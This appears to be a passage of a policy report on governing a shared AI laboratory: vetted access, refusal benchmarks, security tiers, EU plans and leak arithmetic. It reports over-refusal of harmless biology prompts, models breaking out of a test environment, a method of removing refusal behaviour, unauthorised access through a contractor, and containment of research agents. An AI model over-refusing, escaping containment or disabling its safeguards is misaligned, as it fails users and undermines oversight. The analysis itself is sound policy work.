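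Vetted access depends on classifying answers correctly, and Wybitul considers three ways to do it. A company could train a separate model for each set of credentials, which would be secure but might mean maintaining dozens of models. It could use an external classifier, as companies already do, but a classifier weaker than the main model may miss sensitive answers. Or it could concentrate each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module inside the model, which would have to switch on before the model could use that knowledge. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge. Nobody had tested this third approach when Wybitul proposed it.

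Wybitul argues that where models already refuse too much, the scheme can only improve matters, since honest users gain access and everyone else is no worse off. That holds only if vetting is nearly perfect. Otherwise, some answers that the model used to refuse to everybody will reach people who shouldn't have them.

Where models refuse too little, new checks would burden honest users. Wybitul estimates that only 0.85% of queries to Claude concern pathogens, so even a crude rule requiring verification for all of them would affect few conversations. But that average includes millions of people who never ask about biology, and the rule might apply to most of a virologist's queries at work.

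Some problems remain even if the classifier works:

- Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that honest researchers need, so no piece would be safe to restrict or to release.
- A biosafety certificate shows that someone has had training, but it does not show what they intend. Someone with valid credentials could still misuse an answer or share it.
- Researchers in countries without a suitable certificate could lose access. Wybitul suggests manual approval for them, which would be slow.
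- The provider would hold a record linking named people to sensitive questions, which hackers or governments might want.

An attacker could also spread the pieces of a request over several companies, as a cloud customer can split a large training run among providers. A shared laboratory that hosted models for many institutions would see more of the request, but it would also hold more private records.

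### What biology filters refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic also use vetted access for biology. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to approved organisations. Anthropic's Fable models at first blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so biologists had to use a weaker model. Anthropic worked with the US government on a programme to let life scientists use Mythos models. By November, researchers could apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

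BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests which biology prompts models will answer for users without vetted access. Experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers. The most dangerous tier covers a narrow set of topics that SecureBio thinks models should restrict. The middle tier covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. The lowest tier covers ordinary biology, including harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

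The benchmark gives each model two scores. The refuse score is the share of prompts from the upper two tiers that the model refuses, and the permit score is the share of harmless prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would have a refuse score of 100% and a permit score of 0%.

*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) found that these scores can change after a company releases a model. The table gives the largest changes it described.

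| Model | Period | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Between two tests for the original BioTIER paper | Rose from 46% to 74% | Held steady |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 October to early November 2026 | Fell from 88.5% to about 80% | Stayed at about 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November 2026 | Stayed near 99% | Rose from 37.3% to 56.7% |

In late October, Opus 5.5 refused or blocked nearly two-thirds of the harmless prompts. A week later it answered more than half of them, and its handling of the dangerous ones barely changed. This suggests that many of the earlier refusals had added little safety. Grok 4.7, by contrast, answered almost every harmless prompt, but also about a fifth of those it should have refused.

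SecureBio attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to filters outside the models. Gemini also shifted from "soft" refusals in the model's replies to blocks by a separate classifier. A developer can adjust such a filter without retraining the model, so a safety report published at launch may be wrong a month later. SecureBio tracked models from ten developers, and most of the others stayed about the same during the month.

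BioTIER measures the responses a general user gets. A model can therefore have a high refuse score even if tiered access fails and verified scientists cannot get answers to middle-tier prompts. A shared laboratory could test this by running the same prompts from accounts with different credentials. The scores also measure refusals, not harm or the effort needed to get a refused answer another way.

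### How long the barriers matter

Vetting limits who can misuse a model only until people can download one of similar ability. A dangerous user who failed Anthropic's checks could then download that model and remove its safeguards.

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate Mythos Preview and mostly reflect general ability, so the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter. If they held for Mythos Preview, a comparable open-weight model would appear between July and December 2026.

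Anthropic's forecast was somewhat later. In June it expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Kimi K2.7's success with the flaws from the Amazon report is weak evidence of how close open models had come, because those flaws were simple. The success does show that strict filters on Fable 5 were not keeping that skill from anyone.

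A delay of a few months is useful if defenders spend it repairing software. By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found an average of about 200 serious flaws each. A partner that could confirm and fix five a week would need 40 weeks, which is longer than the gap in either estimate. Users would then still have to install the updates. Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck. A shared laboratory with a similar tool therefore has reason to spend as much on helping maintainers with repairs as on vetting them.

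Each new frontier model stays ahead of downloadable models for a while, so a laboratory at the frontier would always have something worth restricting. A laboratory six months behind might be vetting people for access to abilities that anyone could already get by downloading a model. Its checks would then mostly inconvenience defenders, because attackers would not bother to apply.

Access grades should therefore loosen as models age. OpenAI's tiers already work roughly this way, since Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on older models but not on Astra. A shared laboratory could review each grade every few months against the best open-weight model and relax the checks on any ability that model already has. The laboratory would have to test each ability separately, because an open model that matches an older closed one at writing code may still be worse at attacking a network.

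## Blueprints for a shared laboratory that combine both policies

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of their access rules for models they had already trained. A shared laboratory would have to decide who gets access earlier, because partners from several countries would want to know at the start of a project whether they could take part. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has designed a European CERN for AI that would first classify a piece of research by how dangerous its results might be, then use that classification to decide who may work on it.

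The centre published the design in two parts. *CERN for AI: The EU's Seat at the Table* (Juijn, Pataki et al., 2024) set out the security rules. The 2025 blueprint added a procedure for choosing research, a set of boards, and grades of membership. The laboratory would train general-purpose models and cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

### Two security tiers

Juijn and colleagues sort the laboratory's work using RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The budgets in the table are rough guides to what attackers at each level can spend.

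| Level | Attacks it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most attacks by professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading hacking organisations, such as state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those organisations | $1 billion |

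Most research would go in the lower tier, at SL1 to SL2. This includes practical applications and interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Partner companies could take part, and the laboratory would share much of the work openly. The upper tier, at SL3 to SL4, could hold:

- models whose abilities pass risk thresholds set by the laboratory, similar to those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI
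- a risk unit that collects reports of AI threats and dangerous model abilities, then warns the governments or agencies concerned
- some defensive programmes, such as automated cybersecurity, detecting disinformation and gathering intelligence.

Models enter the upper tier because of their test results and defensive programmes because of their subject. The flaw-finder would therefore start in the upper tier as a cybersecurity programme, even if its first versions found nothing. A general coding model that developed the same skill by accident would enter only after somebody had tested it.

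For the upper tier, Juijn and colleagues would store weights centrally, limit which employees can reach them, employ full-time guards, and use decoy systems to help catch intruders. They want stricter protection against the laboratory's own staff, at SL4, with occasional integrity tests and a programme to detect insider threats. A government that wanted upper-tier results would first have to meet demanding cybersecurity requirements.

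These protections look too weak for a laboratory at the frontier. Juijn and colleagues expect a project of this size to attract attackers with budgets of $1 million to $10 million, but a rival government that could save tens of billions by stealing the results might well spend more. Juijn and colleagues accept that the upper tier may later have to rise to SL5, or that the laboratory may need a third tier. Money alone may not be enough to provide that protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that a developer may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. The 2024 budget also has no separate line for security, dividing €31.5 billion among chips, network equipment, buildings, staff, energy and operations.

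### How a programme gets its tier

The Centre for Future Generations borrows its research procedure from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. The agency gives a programme director money and unusual freedom to work on one ambitious problem for a limited time.

Under the blueprint, a would-be director gets three months to refine a proposal with a panel of outside experts. By the end, the director must have a strategy, a list of the resources needed, measures of success and checkpoints. The panel recommends whether to go ahead. If the laboratory's leaders approve the programme, they place it in the upper or lower tier, and it runs for five to seven years.

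The tier largely determines who does the work. In most lower-tier programmes, the director would coordinate universities, institutes and companies across Europe. Upper-tier programmes would almost always use an in-house team at a central site, with very little outside collaboration. The centre's main reason is that some programmes will produce dual-use insights, such as advances in AI cybersecurity that attackers could use. A single team also makes leaks easier to prevent. If ten universities worked on the flaw-finder, the working attacks it produced would be stored on ten networks, most of them probably no better protected than SL2.

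In-house teams also suit work that needs the same people for years, such as training a large model, so not every in-house programme would be secret. Letting many countries host lower-tier research would also make it politically easier for them to accept a single site for the sensitive work.

A professor in Lisbon who proposed the flaw-finder would probably have to move to the central site to direct it. Colleagues who stayed in Lisbon would lose their part in the project, however trustworthy they were.

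The design therefore depends on predicting what each programme will produce and on vetting everyone who works in the upper tier. The leaders need the prediction to choose a tier, and the difficulty of making such predictions is what makes research restrictions hard in biology. Putting a harmless programme in the upper tier by mistake would do less harm than banning it, because the programme could still run with fewer partners and publications. Even good vetting will not protect a dangerous result that the leaders mistakenly put in the lower tier.

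The blueprint is less clear about when to refuse research altogether. It suggests choosing programmes that fit the laboratory's mission, could have very large benefits, and would not happen otherwise. None of these criteria concerns misuse. A proposal to design more contagious viruses, so that vaccine makers could prepare for them, might meet all three. The leaders could place it under the strictest security, but they would have no stated rule for turning it down. A laboratory that adopted this design would also need a short list of projects it will not do in either tier.

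### When a lower-tier programme yields a surprise

The Centre for Future Generations does not appear to say who may move a running programme from one tier to the other. This matters because the leaders assign the tier before the research has produced any results.

Suppose five universities are working on a lower-tier programme to make AI systems reason more reliably, one of the blueprint's examples of basic research. In the second year, a doctoral student discovers that the programme's new method makes an ordinary model far better at finding software flaws. All five universities already have the code, and the student has submitted a paper.

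Several people could warn of a danger. The programme's panel continues to advise the laboratory's Director of Research, and outside experts review progress at milestones. The laboratory's Safety and Security Framework would set stricter protections for models that pass certain thresholds, but a threshold for finished models may not cover a training method described in a paper. The Director of Security would help enforce the framework but could not easily resist an Executive Director who wanted to publish, because the Executive Director can overrule and dismiss the other directors.

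Moving the programme up would be difficult even if everyone agreed. The laboratory could stop further sharing and ask the universities to delete their files, but the researchers would still know the method. An in-house programme would be much easier to reclassify, because the results would still be on the laboratory's own machines. The leaders therefore have good reason to keep doubtful programmes in-house at first. But if they do this too often, they will take work away from the countries that expected to host it.

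The laboratory could reduce the problem by making it easier to tighten access than to loosen it. The Director of Security or the programme's own director could immediately move the work to a more restricted level for 30 days, the period the MIRI draft treaty allows for an emergency change to its research rules. The member countries' board would then decide whether to keep it there. Before joining, partners would have to sign contracts that allow for this and that require them to stop work and report any dangerous result, as the American biology policy does.

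### Releasing the models

The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the laboratory provide access to its most advanced models in one of three ways, depending on the risk. At first, the laboratory would publish the weights so that small companies could build on models they could not afford to train. If models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to qualified companies in return for funding. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and answer queries through its own service.

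Licensing is the riskiest of these arrangements for a dangerous model because each company would hold a copy of the weights, and a thief would target the least secure copy. A laboratory that spent heavily to reach SL4 would gain little if one licensee protected the same weights at SL2. The laboratory could require licensees to meet its own security level or to run the weights inside a secure research environment.

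The laboratory might stay at the licensing stage for too long because licensing is convenient. Its funding plan favours licensing over serving models directly, since other companies would deal with customers and the laboratory could concentrate on research. To answer queries itself, it would have to hire a new product team. According to the blueprint, however, a query service could earn more than the research costs, so the laboratory might eventually have a financial reason to switch.

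In the 2024 report, Juijn and colleagues also thought that if outside developers released the best models openly, the laboratory should build on them instead of repeating the work. They wanted governments to restrict open releases if new models had dangerous dual-use abilities, in which case the laboratory should develop its own closed models in the upper tier. They also thought the laboratory might start with open models and close off the most capable work later.

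A European laboratory that matched the leading companies' 2026 models would probably have to withhold the weights of its best model, though it could still publish those of weaker ones.

### Boards and voting

Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the Member Representative Board. They would appoint the Executive Director and approve major decisions to scale up or release models, but leave daily management to the laboratory's leaders. The Centre for Future Generations prefers a board of politicians to one of scientists or industrialists because it thinks governments would otherwise use their influence behind the scenes.

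Two boards of independent experts would advise them. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish part of its findings. It would also advise on which programmes to start and draft a plan for changing the laboratory's governance as AI improves. The plan might, for example, require wider security clearances for staff once models reach a certain level of ability.

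The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger training runs and on how widely to distribute a model. It would help the leaders write the Safety and Security Framework and would later audit whether they followed it, so it would partly be checking its own work. Neither board could block a release that the politicians wanted.

The centre suggests weighting votes partly by each country's investment and requiring a supermajority for major decisions. At CERN, every member state has one vote. Weighted voting may persuade large countries to pay, but it would give the governments that had invested the most in a valuable model the most say over whether it was safe to sell.

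### What a partial member gets for its money

The blueprint has two grades of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the upper tier. Partial members would have access only to lower-tier work, such as non-sensitive basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would pay, though full members would pay substantially more.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes EU and European Economic Area countries as founders, along with Britain, Canada and Switzerland. Countries that joined later might have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full membership. Companies from full-member countries could still lose access if they had worrying ties to governments the laboratory did not trust. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could join some programmes under strict security rules.

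A partial member would help pay for the laboratory's open papers and models, which anyone could read or download for free. Its contribution would mainly buy places for its scientists in shared programmes, and perhaps a share of the income. Juijn and colleagues suggest a shareholder system designed to benefit smaller countries.

This bargain would probably get worse over time, because as models improve, more of them will pass the thresholds and move into the upper tier. A country that joined for the best models could lose access to each new one without having a vote on the thresholds. Even a full member might pay the higher fee and receive no upper-tier results until it had improved its cybersecurity, which would be hardest for the smallest countries.

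The laboratory could make partial membership fairer by charging partial members only for the lower tier's share of the budget. It could also promise to share the defensive results of upper-tier research with them. For example, if the flaw-finder discovered a weakness in a partial member's power grid, the risk unit could warn the grid's operator without giving anyone in that country access to the tool.

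Members that broke the rules could lose their votes first, then their access to sensitive technology, and finally their membership. This would help the laboratory avoid a long delay like CERN's with Russia. But the rules would also have to specify how many votes it takes to suspend a member's access and how quickly that must happen.

### Borrowing from level 4 laboratories

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, written for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) consider what countries would need if they became worried enough about highly advanced AI to develop it together. According to a summary by PYMNTS, they weigh this against a national "AGI Manhattan Project", then discuss the joint laboratory's functions, governance and security. They draw on biosafety level 4 laboratories for its operating procedures and decision-making.

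RAND's levels rate how well a laboratory keeps thieves out. They do not measure how well it stops something dangerous from escaping, which is the purpose of level 4 precautions. An AI laboratory needs both kinds of protection, as became clear in July 2026, when models broke out of OpenAI's test environment. Some measures, such as cutting a computer off from the internet, make theft harder and also limit what a misbehaving model can reach. Background checks on staff help against spies but do not contain the model.

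Cass-Beggs and colleagues also consider how to protect proprietary details of the research, prevent leaks, and respond if the work reveals a global security threat. These plans would be harder to make for a joint AI laboratory than for a level 4 biological laboratory, which the national government can usually shut down. The members of a joint AI laboratory would have to agree in advance who could stop an experiment, and whether the host country could do so alone.

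Level 4 also suits a narrower range of work than the European design covers. An institution that applied Level 4 precautions everywhere would burden a project on crop disease with controls meant for the most dangerous models. The two-tier system avoids this, but it requires the institution to sort its research correctly.

### Security before capabilities

Brundage would put SL5 security first, while the Centre for Future Generations would raise security as the laboratory's abilities and the threats to it grew.

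When Brundage wrote, he thought the world had large AI data centres and secure ones, but none that were both. Some chips had a protected area that made data harder to steal, but it was too small for a full-size commercial model. He wants governments to push chipmakers to improve this protection. He also suggests that companies could share a guarded site and its power supply while keeping separate chips, and that an agency such as the NSA could regularly try to break in. He warns that too much involvement by security agencies could make the project look like a tool of one government.

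He would judge the effort a success if nobody could remove the weights without a series of highly visible decisions involving many people. He also wants clear rules on who may know about a model and who may change how it behaves. The European blueprint grades access mainly by country and programme. Adding a separate grade for permission to change a model would protect members from one another, because a member's engineers could study the shared model without being able to make it secretly favour their own government.

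Brundage would also distribute distilled models around the world, arguing that advanced AI puts everyone at risk, so everyone deserves something in return. Countries that never joined would benefit, which is fair but gives them less reason to pay. These smaller models could still be dual-use, so the laboratory would have to test each one before deciding whether to release its weights.

Putting security first takes time. Brundage wants the project to build a large lead over its rivals so that it can slow down whenever safety requires it. If the partners waited for SL5 while other companies kept training models, they would fall behind. His plan therefore needs the leading companies to join, while the European laboratory could at least begin without them.

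### What the EU had decided by December 2026

The EU had not built a laboratory based on any of these designs by December 2026. It had started a research network, asked companies to bid for very large computing centres, and planned work on frontier models.

The European Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is a virtual institute that brings together research funding, computing, data and training for scientists. The EU's 2021 regulation on Horizon Europe requires projects to focus exclusively on civil applications, a rule much like CERN's military clause. The regulation also lets the Commission exclude organisations outside the EU from some calls for proposals to protect the EU's strategic interests or security.

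In October 2025 the Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring companies and researchers together on advanced models. European countries have since agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The public-private lab will work on frontier models with more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

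The new laboratory's initial funding is about 3% of the budget in the 2024 report, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because most of that budget was for chips and data centres. Juijn and colleagues allowed about €5.5 billion for staff and operations over three years. If the laboratory could use computers that somebody else had paid for, its initial funding would cover nearly a fifth of those staff and operating costs.

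Those computers could eventually come from AI gigafactories, data centres for training and running advanced models. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven of them. Public funding could reach €10 billion, and private investors are expected to contribute at least €20 billion. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, bidders can choose between two sizes and participating countries will match the EU's money.

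| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU funding for each, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU funding for each, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Capacity after the second phase, compared with Europe's most powerful AI factory | 3 times | At least 4 times |

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the total is committed. This is also the most the EU would pay for all seven sites in the first phase, so the rest probably depends on later decisions.

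*EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that each gigafactory should have at least 100,000 advanced chips. Even if these were only as fast as Nvidia's H100, one site could perform 10²⁶ operations, the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, in about four weeks. Together the seven sites would have more chips than the roughly 400,000 in the think tank's budget. But consortia of companies, public bodies and investors would run them, and no single body would assign research to security tiers.

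The Commission has addressed security in general terms. The sites will include dedicated secure cloud environments for users, ITPro reports. The Commission also said that technologies developed there would comply with EU standards on data protection, ethics, safety and security (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). Those standards will not necessarily settle who may train a flaw-finder, since the EU's AI Act exempts much research. Once someone had decided who may train one, secure environments would help a laboratory carry out that decision.

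EuroHPC JU will buy computing time at the gigafactories jointly with participating countries. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that 18 countries, all EU members, had signed the agreement by the end of July. Belgium and the Netherlands were among the nine EU countries that had not. Britain, Canada and Switzerland, which the think tank wanted as founding members of its laboratory, had not signed either.

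The gigafactories will also depend on the United States, which is not a member. The Commission signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware for the sites. In a report to the European Parliament in June, it warned that relying on foreign cloud and AI providers could interrupt services and expose data to other governments, according to McNeil. European-owned data centres would reduce these risks, but the US government could still use export controls to limit the supply of new chips.

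Bids were due by 12 November 2026, and the Commission expected to choose the winners by early 2027. Builders would have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open the sites. The European Future AI Lab is due to start before any site is likely to be ready, so it will probably have to begin on existing supercomputers or rented machines, under their operators' access rules.

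## Six research projects under each policy

Any shared laboratory, including the European Future AI Lab, will have to rule on proposals before anyone knows what the research will produce. Suppose one receives six proposals in its first year, while its members are still arguing over which policy to adopt.

Under the research restriction in this example, the laboratory refuses any project that it expects would make cyberattacks or biological attacks much easier, or general-purpose models much more capable. Under tiered access, it accepts all six projects and decides who may use the compute, models, data and results.

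| Project | Research restriction | Tiered access |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study of an open-weight model | Allowed and published | Allowed and published, except for any new way of disabling safeguards |
| A cheaper training algorithm | Refused | A small team at the central site; the method stays there for a fixed period |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | Refused if the tool writes working attacks | Maintainers get reports on their own software; a few accredited testers can request attacks |
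| A model trained on functional virus data | Refused | Training in a secure research environment; approved vaccine projects send queries; nobody takes the weights away |
| Dangerous-capability tests of a frontier model | Refused unless the rules exempt testing | A small cleared team; full results for the developer, scores for the public |
| AI agents that do AI research | Refused | Isolated machines, a fixed compute budget, and human approval before each large training run |

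### The hard cases

Only the interpretability study gets nearly the same answer under both policies. Anyone can already download the model, so refusing the study would keep only its findings from attackers. Those findings can still be useful to them. In 2024 researchers studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusals depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity. Removing that direction made the models answer requests they would normally have refused. But attackers could already get much the same effect with a little extra training, and developers can use the finding to build safeguards that are harder to remove.

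The more efficient training algorithm is harder to contain because the result is an idea, which departing researchers would take with them. Refusing the project may not achieve much either. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling about threefold a year, a method that cut it tenfold would be about two years ahead of the trend, and a refusal might delay the method by roughly that long.

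The flaw-finder suits tiered access better. Companies already have such tools, so refusing the project would mostly deprive the members' own defenders. If the tool were allowed to find flaws but not to write attacks, maintainers might waste time on false alarms, because they often want a working attack as proof that a reported flaw is real.

A leak of the virus model could contribute to a pandemic, but the model could also help vaccine makers by predicting which variants will escape immunity. AI agents are making tiered access less safe by reducing the need for rare skills to use the model. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, agents can increasingly do parts of dual-use biology, including using biological AI models to redesign viral proteins, though they were still inconsistent over a longer design process.

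The laboratory could accept part of the virus project, training the model on how antibodies recognise existing viruses but leaving out data on changes that make a virus spread better than its natural strains. It is uncertain how much medical benefit would be lost by leaving out that data. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no broad agreement on how far experiments that enhance dangerous pathogens had directly led to vaccines or treatments.

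A restriction that covered dangerous-capability tests would defeat its own purpose, because the laboratory needs those tests to find out which models are dangerous. The policy would have to exempt testing and define who counts as a tester, which amounts to tiered access for that activity.

The research agents fit neither policy well. Vetting covers people, but here the agents choose many of the steps, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Restricting the research is also hard because nobody can say in advance what the agents will find. They might discover the cheaper training algorithm that the laboratory had refused to work on. The laboratory could limit which networks, data and machines the agents can reach, and review each important result as if it were a new proposal before anyone outside the team sees it.

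### How often each policy goes wrong

Both policies make mistakes, and some simple arithmetic shows what kind. The inputs are illustrative.

Suppose reviewers enforcing a restriction receive 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are hazardous. If they miss 20% of the hazardous ones and wrongly stop 10% of the rest, four hazardous projects go ahead. The reviewers stop 114 projects, of which only 16 are hazardous and 98 are harmless.

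Suppose 20,000 people apply for access under the other policy, and 10 of them are ill-intentioned. The checks catch 90% of those ten and wrongly reject 5% of everyone else. One ill-intentioned person gets in, and the laboratory refuses nine ill-intentioned applicants and about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the people it refuses are ill-intentioned.

Vetting produces so many false alarms because the people it is meant to catch are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that this rarity affects the ratio of false alarms to real catches far more than the test's accuracy does. In one of its examples, 10 of 10,000 security employees are spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also accuse about 1,600 innocent people, even if it were more accurate than the council thought likely in practice. At those error rates, the shared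 laboratory would admit two of its ten ill-intentioned applicants and refuse about 3,200 honest ones.

The council also warned that screening can make an organisation less secure. Good candidates may not apply, and managers who trust the test may relax other precautions.

Programmes that only check records refuse far fewer people. The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and refused 18 people, or about 0.4%. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. At that rate, the shared laboratory would refuse about 85 of its 20,000 applicants.

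This figure could replace the assumed 5% for a laboratory that relied on a similar check, but not the assumed 90%, because nobody knows how many ill-intentioned people the check misses. Of the 18 people refused, seven were in the country illegally, six had serious criminal convictions and three used illegal drugs. None of these facts shows that someone planned an attack. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist with authorised access at an Army laboratory.

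### Mistakes in reviewing projects

Error rates for project review are even harder to find, since few hazardous proposals reach a reviewer. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four projects reviewed under the 2017 US framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program received two requests for restricted experiments in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both. These numbers cover only referrals, so they give little indication of whether 20 in 1,000 is a realistic share of hazardous proposals. Three years after GAO recommended standard terms for deciding which proposals to refer, the health department had not adopted them.

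The 2025 pause on American virus research suggests how far reviewers can disagree. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed those they judged safe. NIH's leaders ordered them to submit the full list for suspension, according to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The leaders said the president's order required this.

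Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, cites a Washington Post report that the list included nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. NIH had flagged about 40 projects in total, so if its reviewers were right, at least a quarter of the suspensions were mistakes. That is well below the 86% in the illustrative example, but the report covers only tuberculosis, and the group wanted the studies to continue.

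In the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025), 40 organisations complained that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostics. They did not estimate the harm, and it may never be possible to do so. In *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the Congressional Research Service could not even establish which of 36 projects the government finally stopped after its earlier 2014 pause.

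### What review and security cost

Background checks can be fairly quick. The FBI had 3,855 applications for access to dangerous pathogens waiting in November 2003, soon after its checks began, but by the end of 2004 it routinely processed applications within 45 days.

Approving a laboratory can take much longer. The Federal Select Agent Program reviewed 15 new laboratory applications in 2024. Twelve of them had arrived in earlier years, and one that it approved dated from 2019. A university that wanted to host restricted AI work might face a similar wait if inspectors had to approve its buildings and computers first.

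Security rules also seem to make research more expensive. *Pathogen Security* describes a study in which Dias and colleagues compared how many papers American funding produced before and after 2002, when controls on dangerous pathogens tightened.

| Subject of the research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
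| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which the rules did not cover | 26 | 17 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the controlled pathogens had become two to five times as expensive. The rules probably explain only part of this, because output per dollar also fell for the uncontrolled bacterium and the study did not account for changes in the type of research. Work on anthrax and Ebola continued under the tight controls, whereas a ban would have ended it, and the total number of papers rose because funding grew.

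### The chance of a leak

Vetting the users is only part of the problem, since the laboratory's own staff could also leak a result. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year. The probability that one person keeps it is 1 − *p*. If the *n* people act independently, the probability that all of them keep it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

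1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, an illustrative figure, the chance is about 5% a year for 50 people and 63% for 1,000. Over a five-year project, it rises to 22% for the team of 50. A laboratory that wanted to keep the annual risk below 10% could tell at most about 105 people.

A team of 50 is large enough to be realistic, since the 230 organisations in the Federal Select Agent Program had an average of about 39 approved people each. *Trimming tiers* explains that the American rules also require laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens to restrict how many people have access and to give staff annual briefings on insider threats.

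Grimes (2016) used a similar formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to ask whether large conspiracies could last. He estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed.

| Secret | People who might have known | Years before exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
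| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Even the highest estimate is a quarter of the assumed 0.1%. Using it lowers the annual chance of a leak to 1.2% for 50 people and 22% for 1,000. But Grimes deliberately kept his estimates low by counting far more people than probably knew each secret. If only 1,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, the estimate for that case would be 30 times higher. On the other hand, all three of his cases are secrets that came out, because he had no way to include secrets that lasted.

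His cases also involve wrongdoing, which people may expose out of conscience. Someone who sells model weights has a different motive, and the estimates do not cover outside hackers.

Theft records also suggest a low figure. No one reported a theft to the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024, when about 8,900 people had access. If each had an independent 0.03% chance of stealing something that year, the chance of at least one theft would have been more than 90%. However, a laboratory may notice a missing vial more easily than a copied file, because copying leaves the original in place. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the first American laws after the anthrax letters concentrated on who could hold and move dangerous organisms, so they offer little evidence about leaks of information.

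People who leave a project still count towards *n* if they remember the secret. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) amended the original paper's formula, removing the suggestion that a secret could become safer over time as the people who knew it died. The yearly risk of a leak may fall as they die, but the total chance that someone has leaked the secret cannot fall.

### When people's risks are linked

The formula changes if people are likely to leak at the same time. Suppose *p* still averages 0.1%, but is 1% in one bad year out of ten, perhaps after large pay cuts, and zero otherwise. With 1,000 people, a leak is almost certain in the bad year. The average chance of at least one leak is therefore about 10% a year, down from 63%, but the bad year brings about ten leaks. This is an improvement for a single secret that one leak would destroy, but a laboratory with many secrets could lose several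 at once.

But a shared weakness often adds to the individual risks. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day the company announced it. Fortune reported that they still had access two weeks later. Halving the number of approved users would not have closed that route.

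If a shared supplier gives outsiders a 2% chance of getting in each year, the total risk for a team of 50 rises from about 5% to 7%. Cutting the team to ten people would reduce it to 3%, but no cut could bring it below 2%. At that point, the laboratory would do better to spend its money on the supplier's security than on further background checks.

Copies of an AI agent are an extreme case of linked risk because they share the same model's weaknesses. An instruction that misleads one copy may mislead them all, so for security purposes a thousand copies are closer to one employee with many accounts than to a thousand separate employees.

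### Conditions that favour each policy

We can compare the policies by combining the reviewers' errors with the leak formula. The same reviewers would sort projects under both policies, so the four hazardous projects they miss would run without special protection either way. A restriction would stop the other 114, while tiered access would run them under tight security.

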